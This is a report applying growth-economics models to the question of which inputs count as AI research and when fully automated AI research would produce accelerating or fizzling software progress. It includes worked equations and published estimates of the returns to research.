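# Accumulable and Fixed Inputs as a Boundary for Automated AI Research

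## Research inputs and growth models

AI research and development is the work of improving AI systems by thinking up changes to how a model learns, writing code to test them, running the experiments and interpreting the results. AI systems now do a good deal of this work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents (models that write and run code on their own) are speeding up AI research, and where their performance remains uneven.

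Suppose the weak spots disappeared and AI systems did all of this work, from the first idea to the final analysis. Two people could agree that this had happened and still disagree about whether AI had automated AI research, because they define "research" differently. One might count only the work researchers do, and conclude that AI research had been automated. The other might also count making the chips that AI systems run on and producing the data they learn from, because research would slow down if the supply of either stopped growing.

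The published definitions differ in the same way. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, count collecting data and designing and manufacturing better hardware as AI research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, list only coming up with ideas, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results. Their list includes data, as part of designing experiments, but not chip-making. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence distinguishes "AI research" from "AI production", which includes chips, the plants that make them, the makers of the plants' equipment, and power stations. According to the same post, a change of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast for people who expect powerful AI within a few years. Toner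 and colleagues report that workshop participants who expected rapid progress and those who expected a plateau easily talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation would proceed.

Growth theory, the branch of economics that studies why output rises over time, is useful here because it has long separated inputs that respond to progress from those that do not.

### Four inputs and a production function

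AI research draws on four inputs. Cognitive labor is the work of having ideas, writing code and deciding what to try next. Compute is the amount of calculation a laboratory can run in a given month, some of it for experiments and some for running the AI systems that do research. Data is the text, images, recorded behavior and graded problems from which models learn. Hardware is the chips and the factories, machines and power supply behind them. Compute is listed separately from hardware because a laboratory can move compute from one use to another in an afternoon, whereas adding to the world's stock of chips means making more in factories that take years to build.

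Economists connect inputs to output with a production function, a rule that takes the quantity of each input and returns the quantity of output. A bakery's production function turns flour, ovens and bakers' hours into loaves. A research production function turns researchers' time, chips and data into improvements in technology. For this report, the most important property of such a function is how strongly output responds to each input. Economists measure this with the elasticity, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define as the percentage change in output that follows from a 1% change in one input while the others stay fixed. If loaves rise with the square root of bakers' hours, the elasticity is 0.5. In that case, 1% more hours yield about 0.5% more bread, and twice the hours yield only 41% more. When output depends on an input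 raised to some power, the elasticity is the exponent, which is why growth equations contain so many exponents.

Inputs also differ in whether several people can use the same one at once. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021), a survey by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, uses the example of office work. Giving a million workers computers takes a million computers, but someone has to write the code of a spreadsheet program only once for all of them to use it. Economists call the computer a rival good and the code a nonrival one. A firm that builds an exact copy of its factory, with the same machines and number of workers, should therefore get twice the output without having to invent its product again, and more than twice if it also improves the design. Nonrivalry is the source of these increasing returns, and it explains why technology can keep raising income per person when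 adding more machines of the same kind eventually cannot.

In AI research, people's time and chip time are rival, because an hour of chip time spent on one experiment is not available for another. A better training algorithm is nonrival, since every chip can run it at the same time. A trained model is a mixed case, because copying the file costs almost nothing but each running copy occupies chips. Data is similarly cheap to copy but often expensive to produce.

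### The idea equation

Several recent models of self-improving AI start from semi-endogenous growth theory, in which ideas get harder to find, so that steady progress needs ever more research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes the theory's central equation as

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology. For a whole economy, that means the stock of useful ideas. For AI, it can stand for the software level, meaning how much useful AI work a unit of physical compute yields with current algorithms. A rough way to track the software level is to measure how quickly the cost of reaching a fixed standard of performance falls. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the cost of training a model to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. By this measure, A doubled about every nine months.

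The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast A is rising. L is the amount of research labor, and δ (delta) is a constant for the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers working in parallel doubles the speed at which they produce ideas. If λ is 0.5, it raises that speed by only 41%, because some researchers try the same things or wait for one another. Ord calls this the stepping-on-toes effect.

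The exponent β (beta) is the important one. It measures how strongly ideas get harder to find as A rises, which Ord calls fishing out, as of a pond whose easy fish have gone. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides of the equation by A, which turns the speed of progress into a growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ L^λ A^(−β)

With L unchanged, every doubling of A now divides the growth rate by 2^β. If β is zero, the level of technology doesn't affect its growth rate, and a constant number of researchers can keep A growing at a constant percentage rate forever. Earlier growth models, including that of the economist Paul Romer, had this feature. They also implied that an economy with more researchers should grow permanently faster, which is known as the scale effect. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialized countries contradicts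 this effect, and proposed a modified version of Romer's model to fit the record.

The evidence for a positive β has since become fairly broad. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with research results across industries, products and firms, and found that effort rose substantially while research productivity fell sharply. Its best-known case is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers by the end of the period studied as in the early 1970s. From these findings, Jones derives a β of about 0.2 for chip density and about 3 for the productivity of the US economy as a whole. If the number of researchers stays the same, a doubling of chip density therefore lowers its growth rate by 13%, while a doubling of US productivity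 cuts its growth rate to an eighth.

The figure of 3 assumes that λ is 1, but the data determine only the ratio of λ to β, so a λ of 0.5 would bring β down to 1.5. The gap between 3 and 0.2 is also partly due to what A measures, since a 1% gain in the productivity of the whole economy is a far bigger achievement than 1% more transistors on a chip. Neither figure comes from AI. However, Cunningham and colleagues report similar results from historical studies of software and AI algorithms, where progress by itself, with no help from AI in doing the research, does not sustain its own growth rate.

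### What happens when research effort is fixed

With the simplest values, λ = β = 1, and L held constant, the exponent on A is zero, so technology gains the same absolute amount every year. If A starts at 1 and gains 0.1 a year, it grows by 10% in the first year. After ten years A is 2, and the same gain is 5% of the total, so the growth rate has halved. The next doubling, from 2 to 4, takes twenty years, and the one after that takes forty.

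Hiring more staff raises growth only temporarily. If the laboratory doubles its staff in year ten, the yearly gain rises to 0.2 and growth returns to 10%. By year twenty, A has reached 4 and growth has fallen back to 5%. The level of technology stays permanently higher than it would have been without the extra staff, but its growth rate does not. To hold growth at 10%, the laboratory would have to double its staff each time A doubled.

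The general rule follows from the growth-rate equation. Growth stays constant only if L^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β. If research labor grows at a rate n, then L^λ grows at λn. If technology grows at a rate g, then A^β grows at βg. Setting the two equal gives

g = λn/β

On a balanced growth path, everything grows at a constant rate. The growth rate of technology then depends on how fast research effort is growing, while the size of that effort affects only the level of technology. The ratio λ/β, which later models usually write as r, is the returns to research. Each 1% of growth in research effort yields r% of growth in technology. In the case of Moore's Law, research effort rose eighteenfold over about four decades, or about 7% a year, while chip density grew about 35% a year. Dividing 7 by 35 gives the β of 0.2, again with λ at 1.

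In the long run, an economy's growth in L comes from population growth, but Jones estimates that population growth accounts for only about 20% of US growth since 1950. Most of the rest came from longer schooling, a better match of talent to jobs and a rising share of people working in research. None of these can continue forever; the share of people in research, for example, cannot exceed 100%. AI companies face a more extreme version of the same limit. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that total staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. A company with 5,000 employees that kept doubling every year would need more people than there are on Earth within 21 years.

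Population growth also comes from outside the model, so research progress does not raise it. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, call labor accumulable if reinvesting output can increase its stock. Human labor is not accumulable, at least over the years or decades at issue. AI labor might be, because a company can spend its revenue on running more AI systems. In that case, they argue, semi-endogenous models generally lead to explosive growth.

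### Three regimes of growth

How much hangs on such a feedback can be seen with a single equation. Let y be any quantity whose size affects the speed of its own increase, and write

dy/dt = y^p

The long-run behavior of y depends on whether the exponent p is below, equal to or above one. Each doubling of y takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. The table shows how long the first three doublings take, starting from y = 1, in arbitrary units of time.

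| p | First doubling | Second | Third | Path of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | straight line |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.66 | quadratic curve |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | exponential |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | infinite at time 1 |

When p is below one, growth fizzles, meaning that the percentage growth rate shrinks, although y keeps rising and eventually passes any level. When p is exactly one, growth is exponential, at a constant rate. Cunningham and colleagues call this case a knife-edge because the slightest change in p moves growth into one of the other two cases. When p is above one, the growth rate rises as y rises. Each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. That time is one unit when p = 2 and ten units when p = 1.1.

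Nobody need believe in the infinity. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real quantity to reach it, and treats the vertical line on the graph as a sign that some limit the equation omits must take over before then. The curve may still describe a long stretch of growth well before that happens. (Equations of other forms can also produce growth faster than exponential with no such vertical line.)

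With L held fixed, Jones's idea equation has the form dy/dt = y^p, up to a constant, with p = 1−β, so any positive β puts p below one. The estimates give p = −2 for the US economy and p = 0.8 for chip density, so even in the more favorable field, growth would slow with a constant research staff. An explosion needs something that raises the exponent. The obvious candidate is an L that grows with A, as it would if better software let the same chips run more AI researchers.

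### Good's claim

The idea that machines could improve themselves without limit predates these models. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, this machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

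Machines can keep designing better machines without producing an explosion. For example, the first such machine might design a successor 10% better than itself, that successor might manage a further 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on, with each gain half the one before. Every machine would design a better one, as Good supposed, but none would ever be more than 22% better than the first. An explosion requires a further assumption about the size of the gains and the time they take, which in the terms used above is that p is greater than one. Cunningham and colleagues object to Good's passage on these grounds, arguing that full automation of the research need not bring an explosion if ideas become harder to find or if some input the machines cannot supply holds them back.

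The limiting input could well be something other than thought. Good's argument concerns design, which is cognitive labor, but a machine that outthinks every engineer still needs chips to run on and chip time to test its designs. Diminishing returns alone do not refute him. In Jones's equation, growth fizzles out when research labor, L, is fixed and β, which measures diminishing returns, is positive, and a machine that does the researchers' work removes the reason for holding L fixed. Good's "unquestionably" was too strong, but whether he was wrong about the explosion depends on whether each improvement in AI brings enough additional research input to offset the diminishing returns.

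## The boundary as the set of inputs that AI progress can increase

If an explosion depends on how much research input each improvement in AI brings with it, then the boundary of AI research should include the inputs whose supply grows because of AI progress, or because of the output that progress makes possible, over the period considered. These inputs are accumulable. Inputs whose supply would have been the same without that progress are fixed and lie outside the boundary.

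The criterion compares two worlds that are identical today except that the software level is 10% higher in one. An input is accumulable over a year if, a year later, the world with better software has more of it. If both worlds have the same amount, the input is fixed, even if it has doubled in both.

Whether AI progress can increase an input depends on whose supply one measures. Cunningham and colleagues point out that "output" in their models can mean a country's GDP or one AI company's revenue. A single company with rising revenue can buy more chips or hire more researchers without raising prices much. This is less true of all AI companies together, since a researcher who joins one laboratory has often just left another.

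Whether an input is accumulable also depends on the era. For most of history human labor was accumulable, because better farming fed more people and some of those people found better ways to farm. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) report in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* that world population took about 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million, and that the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. In the middle of the twentieth century, population growth slowed in richer countries although technology kept improving. People were no less useful to research, but their number had stopped growing in response to it. Erdil and Besiroglu connect this change with the end of accelerating economic growth.

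### Automated, accumulable and essential

Accumulability is easy to confuse with two other properties. An input is automated if AI does the work of supplying it, and essential if research stops without it. An input often has all three properties, but it can have some without the others.

A boundary based on which inputs AI progress can increase differs from one based on who does the work, such as the test on Planned Obsolescence of how much a company would slow down if it fired its technical staff. If AI systems and robots run a chip factory by themselves at full capacity, its output is automated but fixed, because better software cannot raise this year's supply above what the machines allow. If an AI company instead uses its growing revenue to buy chips from a factory full of human workers, AI does none of the factory's work, but the chips are accumulable because AI progress still increases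 the company's supply.

A required human sign-off is an essential and fixed input. Suppose a laboratory requires a person to approve every change to its training code, and its five reviewers can each approve ten changes a day. While AI systems propose 40 changes a day, the rule barely slows the work. When they propose 5,000, the laboratory can still adopt only 50. The sign-off has become a bottleneck, although it was just as essential before. AI might well be able to review the changes as well as the five reviewers do. Cunningham and colleagues call research automatable when AI can make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at equal cost, and they note that people might still do the work because of regulation or slow adoption. If AI can review as well as people, dropping the rule would make reviewing accumulable almost at once, with no change in what AI can do.

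Some fixed inputs do not limit progress because they are inessential. Once AI writes code as well as people do, a laboratory's total programming labor is the sum of human hours and AI hours. If people and AI each supply 1,000 hours a day, people do half the work. If AI hours then rise to 99,000, people do 1% of it, and the fixed number of programmers no longer matters. An essential input also does not limit progress if the loop can keep increasing it. A laboratory staffed only by AI researchers cannot work without them, but each improvement in software gives it more of them.

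A fixed chip cluster is harder to classify because it can supply two different inputs, AI research labor and experiments. Better software lets the same chips supply more research labor, so AI labor is accumulable even though the chips are not. But the chips may not run any more experiments than before, unless better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs.

### The accumulable share

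These distinctions become exact when inputs multiply together, so that a shortage of one can be made up, at a price, with more of another. Let research effort F combine an accumulable input X and a fixed input Z, with weights s and 1−s that add up to one. The weight s is the accumulable share. Suppose that X rises in proportion to the software level A, as AI labor does on a fixed number of chips. Putting this effort in place of L in Jones's idea equation gives

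dA/dt = δ F^λ A^(1−β), where F = X^s Z^(1−s)

F^λ = c^(λs) A^(λs) Z^(λ(1−s)), because X = cA

dA/dt = k A^(1+λs−β), where k = δ c^(λs) Z^(λ(1−s))

The exponent on A exceeds one exactly when λs is greater than β, or equivalently when the returns to research, r, multiplied by s exceed one. The fixed input enters only through the constant k, so more of it makes progress faster but cannot turn a fizzle into an explosion. When s is one, the exponent is 1+λ−β, which Ord obtains by assuming that AI labor is the only input and equals compute times the software level.

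As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a laboratory has λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, so r is 1.6. AI labor has a weight of 0.5 in research effort, experiment compute 0.3 and human review 0.2. The table shows what happens as more of these inputs increase in proportion to the software level.

| Accumulable inputs | s | Exponent on A | Each doubling of A takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 | 41% longer than the last |
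| AI labor | 0.5 | 0.9 | 7% longer |
| AI labor and experiment compute | 0.8 | 1.14 | 9% shorter |
| All three | 1 | 1.3 | 19% shorter |

The difficulty of finding ideas is the same in every row. The forecast changes from a fizzle to an explosion when experiment compute is counted among the inputs that AI progress can increase, because an explosion requires s to exceed 0.625 and AI labor alone does not reach that.

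Suppose now that AI labor is the only accumulable input, and that the stock of experiment chips grows by 10% a year because of factories that chipmakers had already planned. The software level then settles at a growth rate of 24% a year. (The general formula is λwn/(β−λs), where n is the growth rate of the outside input and w its weight.) If the amount of AI labor were constant, there would be no loop and the rate would be 4.8%, a fifth as high. The 24% rate is steady and would begin to fall as soon as the chip stock stopped growing, though an observer might easily mistake it for the start of an explosion.

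In principle, one could estimate s from company accounts. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a laboratory spends its research budget as efficiently as possible, each input's weight equals its share of spending. An input that takes 30% of the budget should therefore have a weight of about 0.3. If moving a dollar from chips to salaries would produce more research, an efficient laboratory would already have moved it. If the laboratory spends inefficiently, the shares still reflect how useful its managers believe each input is. However, Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much laboratories spend on inference compute for research, which is the part of the budget that pays for AI labor.

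Even good accounts would show only the present weights. Multiplying the inputs together assumes that the elasticity of substitution is exactly one, which keeps the weights constant. If the elasticity is below one, the scarce input gains weight as the others become plentiful, so s falls while the loop is running, and a laboratory that meets the condition for an explosion today could fail it a few doublings later.

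The rule also assumes that λ is the same at any scale of effort. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this cannot be right. However many engineers join a robot factory, they will not double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, carry it out and test it before starting on the next one. Trammell therefore adds another input, parallelization technology, meaning the tools for dividing research among many workers and combining the results, such as software for coordinating teams of AI agents. Research can then use only as much effort as this technology allows.

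The criterion applies to parallelization technology too, since AI researchers could presumably improve the tools that coordinate them. In Trammell's model, the outcome depends on how fast they do. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual condition for an explosion still holds. If it improves more slowly but still faster than the technology under study, the explosion happens later. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it climb indefinitely. Trammell notes that hardly anyone has studied which case is realistic. The objection limits the share rule more than the criterion, because it adds another input whose response to AI progress matters.

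### Loops as graphs

Few inputs respond to the software level in exact proportion. If a 1% rise in A raises the supply of an input by only 0.5%, half of that input's weight counts toward s. Such partial responses are awkward to track when one input affects another through several steps, so Cunningham and colleagues use diagrams to do it.

Each node in a diagram is a quantity, such as the software level or the amount of training compute. An arrow runs from each input to what it helps produce, and each arrow has an elasticity. The strength of a path is the product of its elasticities. If a 1% rise in the software level raises AI capabilities by 0.5%, and a 1% rise in capabilities speeds up software research by 0.8%, the path through both arrows has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The total feedback is the sum of the strengths of all paths from the software level back to its own rate of improvement.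 If the total is above one, a 1% higher software level speeds up improvement by more than 1%, and the growth rate rises.

When AI labor is the only accumulable input in the invented laboratory, there are two such paths. One runs directly from the software level to its own improvement, because existing ideas make further ones easier or harder to find, and has a strength of 1−β, or 0.5. The other runs through AI labor and has a strength of λs, or 0.4. The two strengths sum to 0.9, which matches the exponent in the table, so the share rule is a special case of the graph method.

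An input is accumulable if a chain of arrows leads to it from the software level. Fixed inputs have arrows leading out of them but none leading in. In the baseline diagram of Cunningham and colleagues, training compute is fixed. In a later diagram, better AI raises output, which pays for more compute and data. The accumulating quantities listed there are the software level, data, and compute for training, experiments and inference, but not human labor. Compute becomes accumulable because the later diagram includes a slower process that the baseline leaves out.

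A quantity is part of a loop only if a chain of arrows leads back from it as well as to it. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. In their diagram, no arrow leads from broad capabilities back to research, so narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones lag behind. Rapid progress inside the boundary could therefore coexist with slow progress in most uses of AI.

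They call a total above one self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI systems suffice to accelerate progress in AI capabilities without any growth in exogenous inputs (those determined outside the model). The definition must hold those inputs constant because otherwise growth in the chip stock could be mistaken for the effect of the loop. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. With constant elasticities and a single loop variable, the two conditions are the same.

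They chose a new term because "recursive self-improvement" no longer had one clear meaning. Two of the paper's researchers at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, describe three uses of the term in a note on the paper (METR, 2026). Some people apply it to any feedback from AI capabilities to the making of better AI, others only to feedback that produces growth faster than exponential, and others only to AI that improves itself with no human help. Recursive self-improvement is already happening under the broadest use, but Cunningham and colleagues tentatively estimate that the feedback loops are still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration.

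The total can also fall below one after being above it. Suppose an AI system depends on two algorithms that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that algorithm's compute use to zero, the system would be only twice as efficient, because the other would use as much compute as before. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where it is easy to check whether a change has worked, as in making trained models run faster, and less in designing new model architectures. The software level may therefore have a fixed part of its own, and counting all of it as accumulable would overstate the strength of the loop.

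### Rebelo's core of capital goods

The distinction between accumulable and fixed inputs is much older than these models. *Long-Run Policy Analysis and Long-Run Growth* (Rebelo, 1991) examines why some countries keep growing quickly while others stagnate, and whether taxes could explain the difference. This required a model in which growth could continue without technical progress arriving from outside. In Rebelo's model, continued growth depends on a "core" of capital goods that are produced, directly and indirectly, using only inputs that can be accumulated.

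The working-paper version, Rebelo (1990), works this out for an economy with reproducible factors, such as machines and skills, and nonreproducible ones, such as land. Capital is made using only capital, while consumer goods need both capital and land. Because each unit of capital can always produce the same amount of new capital, the stock can grow at a constant rate forever. A country with more land consumes more at every date but grows no faster. If land is also essential for making capital, and returns to scale are constant, growth dies out even when people invest everything.

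The word "indirectly" matters for AI because the supply of an input can depend on human hours that appear nowhere in the research production function. If AI systems write the problems on which new models train, but a person has to check each one, the supply of problems depends on human hours. Deciding whether an input is accumulable thus means following its supply chain back until every remaining link is either accumulable or inessential. Rebelo also allows for inessential inputs, citing models in which one part of output needs only capital and another also needs land. As capital grows, the second part shrinks to a negligible share of the total, much like the human programmers' hours.

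Rebelo's core produces steady growth, which corresponds to an exponent of exactly one. Explosive growth requires a larger exponent. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model of a whole economy, capital is raised to some power and multiplied by a level of technology that research improves. Using the estimates of Bloom and colleagues for the US economy, they put the returns to research at about 0.32, so growth is explosive if the exponent on capital exceeds 0.68. Elsewhere in the paper they give labor a weight of 0.7, which leaves only 0.3 for capital. If AI can do all the work that people do, however, AI workers are a form of capital and the exponent rises to about one. Growth then becomes explosive even if the productivity of research stays the same, because labor has moved from the fixed inputs to the accumulable ones.

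*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) extends this reasoning to a network of research fields in which progress in one raises the productivity of others. In this model, growth explodes if technological and economic feedback together overcome diminishing returns. The economic feedback arises because higher output pays for further research.

Where these works use accumulability, it is a condition for growth or for a feedback loop. The 2025 note by Davidson and colleagues comes closest to using it as a boundary. It requires the inputs to a loop to be accumulable, then describes progressively wider loops through software, chip design and chip production. Nobody seems to have proposed accumulability as a definition of AI research, though, and the criterion is best regarded as an interpretation of the models. It differs from ordinary usage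 by including a chip factory that expands because of AI revenue and excluding a researcher's colleague who has to approve every training run.

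## Cognitive labor once AI can do all of it

Human researchers are a fixed input, because higher output no longer raises population. Even if it did, a child born today would not join a laboratory for more than twenty years. High pay may draw physicists and mathematicians into AI, but the number of people with the necessary ability and training stays limited.

AI systems that do research are an accumulable input. If AI can do every part of AI research at least as well as the people who do it now, halving the compute each system needs lets the same chips run twice as many. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares such gains to population growth.

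The AI workforce could be very large from the start. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, the chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten in either direction.

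This estimate assumes that an expert-level system needs no more computation to run than today's systems. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider a less favorable case, in which the first such systems need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. But if the software level doubled every 4.5 months, this workforce would grow a hundredfold in two and a half years without any new chips. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much, according to Chan and colleagues.

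### Putting AI labor into the idea equation

Let C be the compute that runs AI researchers, and choose units so that one unit of compute supplies one researcher when the software level A is 1. Research labor is then

L = C·A

which is the effective compute spent on running AI researchers. Putting this into Jones's idea equation, dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β), gives

dA/dt = δ (C·A)^λ A^(1−β)

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^λ A^(1−β)

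dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With a fixed human staff the exponent on A was 1−β, and AI labor adds λ to it. The new exponent is above one exactly when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when the returns to research, r = λ/β, are greater than one. Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

Doubling the software level doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also uses up some of the easier ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. If λ is larger than β, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

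The fixed input C affects only the constant in front. With a λ of 0.6, a laboratory with twice the compute would reach every software level in about two-thirds of the time. So if research needs only labor, a fixed stock of chips does not by itself rule out an explosion.

Eth and Davidson illustrate the race between the two effects with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. If the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, the second six and the third eighteen, the number of papers needed triples each time while the workforce only doubles, so the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If instead each doubling needs only 50% more papers than the last, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and infinitely many of them fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases. In the equation, λ is 1 in both, while β is about 1.58 in the first and 0.58 in the second.

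### How long the doublings take

Chan and colleagues apply the equation to AI using λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of central estimates for three fields of AI research, so λ−β is 0.39. Each doubling of the software level multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long better software takes to halve the compute needed to train a model to a given standard.

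The table compares this case with the steady case and with one where λ−β is −0.2, so each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. All times are in months.

| | λ−β = 0.39 | λ−β = 0 | λ−β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second doubling | 3.4 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Fifth doubling | 1.5 | 4.5 | 7.8 |
| Ninth doubling | 0.5 | 4.5 | 13.6 |
| All nine | 17 | 41 | 75 |

Nine doublings raise the software level 512-fold. In the first column this takes about 17 months, by which time progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. In the last column it takes more than six years, and progress has slowed to less than a third of its original speed.

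A fizzle can still bring large gains if it starts fast. Eth and Davidson calculate that with r at 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year before slowing further. The first doubling might well take much less than 4.5 months, the pace set by human researchers. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, suppose that a laboratory replaces each researcher with thirty equally capable AI systems, each thinking thirty times as fast. From surveys of AI researchers and simple models, they estimate that software progress would immediately become between 2 and 32 times faster, with a median of 8. An eightfold jump would shorten the 17 months to about two. Like extra compute, it would change how long the doublings take but not whether each one is shorter than the last.

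The value of 1.40 for λ is hard to accept because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the speed of progress, which leaves no room for duplicated effort. Davidson and Houlden use 0.6. If λ is 0.6 and r is the same as in the example, β must be 0.43, and each doubling takes 89% as long as the last instead of 76%. Progress still explodes, but it takes about 37 months instead of 17 to become ten times faster. So r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but the timing depends on λ and β separately.

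### Estimates of the returns to research

As with the β of 3 for the US economy, historical data mostly determine the ratio r and provide little information about λ and β separately. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.974 between US productivity and research effort from 1948 to 2014. For separating λ from β, these 67 years of data are therefore about as informative as three years in which productivity and research effort were uncorrelated.

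The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of productivity by that of research effort. In the US these were 1.41% and 5.15% a year, which gives 0.27. A regression can also use the year-to-year changes, but it breaks down when measured productivity falls, as it did in the US between 1976 and 1983. With enough data, Erdil and colleagues prefer to add random shocks to Jones's equation and find the parameter values that make the observed history most probable. For the US economy this gives an r of about 0.25. When data are scarce, they start with a broad range of possible values and narrow it using the available evidence.

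They could not rule out a λ of zero for the economy, which would mean that the measured number of researchers had no effect on productivity. There may be good reasons to believe that more researchers bring faster progress, but this record is weak evidence for it.

The best software data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers measure how much each change improves its play. Erdil and colleagues converted these improvements into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measured research effort by the number of tests of proposed changes. They estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so r could be slightly above one. For four other fields, they had only an average growth rate for software and a count of people publishing papers. The central estimates of r were 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial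 and error), 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems and 1.1 for linear programming, a standard method of optimization.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, applied a similar method to newer data, counting papers instead of authors, and added language models. Tadepalli compares the number of staff at the leading laboratories, which has doubled about every 9.7 months, with the efficiency of running trained models, which doubles about every nine months. Dividing 9.7 by nine gives an r of about 1.07.

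| Source | What improves | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | US economy | 0.25 | standard error 0.06 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
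| Eth and Davidson | AI software, fixed hardware | none | 0.5–2 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software, fixed hardware | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |

The ranges are not strictly comparable, because the last two are based on judgment and the others are statistical intervals of different widths. Most of the central estimates for AI are above one, but most of the ranges include values below it. Ho and Whitfill's correction for the compute that experiments need would cut their estimates by two-thirds and put all of them below one.

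Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the chess estimate the most weight because the data behind it are the best. That is reasonable on data quality, but a count of tests is closer to a measure of experiments than of thinking, so it is an uncertain guide to what more cognitive labor would achieve. A count of language papers leaves out relevant work from other fields. For example, language models use residual connections, which pass information around the layers of a network and owe much to work in computer vision. If the omitted research grew more slowly than the research in the count, as Ho and Whitfill suspect of academic work, the true r is higher than the estimate.

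The choice of output matters just as much. If software doubles every 4.5 months, as in Chan and colleagues' example, the same growth in staff implies an r of about 2.2 instead of 1.07. Tadepalli notes that published rates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, and finds that learning this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model.

Davidson and Houlden get their median by adjusting the computer-vision figure of 1.4. They double it to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable models, and raise it to about 4 to include gains from fine-tuning, prompting and tools. They then lower it to 3 because the compute for experiments stops growing, to 1.7 because researchers no longer get the easy improvements that come with each increase in hardware scale, and to 1.2 because returns worsen as software nears its limits. Their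 figure includes a weight of one half for labor, so it corresponds to r multiplied by the accumulable share, and the threshold is still one.

Davidson and Houlden conclude that progress would probably (about 60%) accelerate after full automation. They give about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These results depend on how much room for improvement remains. Davidson and Houlden assume that training could become 10^6 to 10^16 times more efficient before software reached its limits, and that r would fall steadily to zero on the way there. With their median values, r drops below one a sixth of the way to the limit (measured in doublings), after a gain of a little under a hundredfold, so growth would stop accelerating long before progress ended.

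### Returns for human and AI researchers

Every estimate of r so far describes research done by people, or by people with some help from AI. Applying these estimates to a fully automated laboratory assumes that λ and β would stay the same when the researchers are machines.

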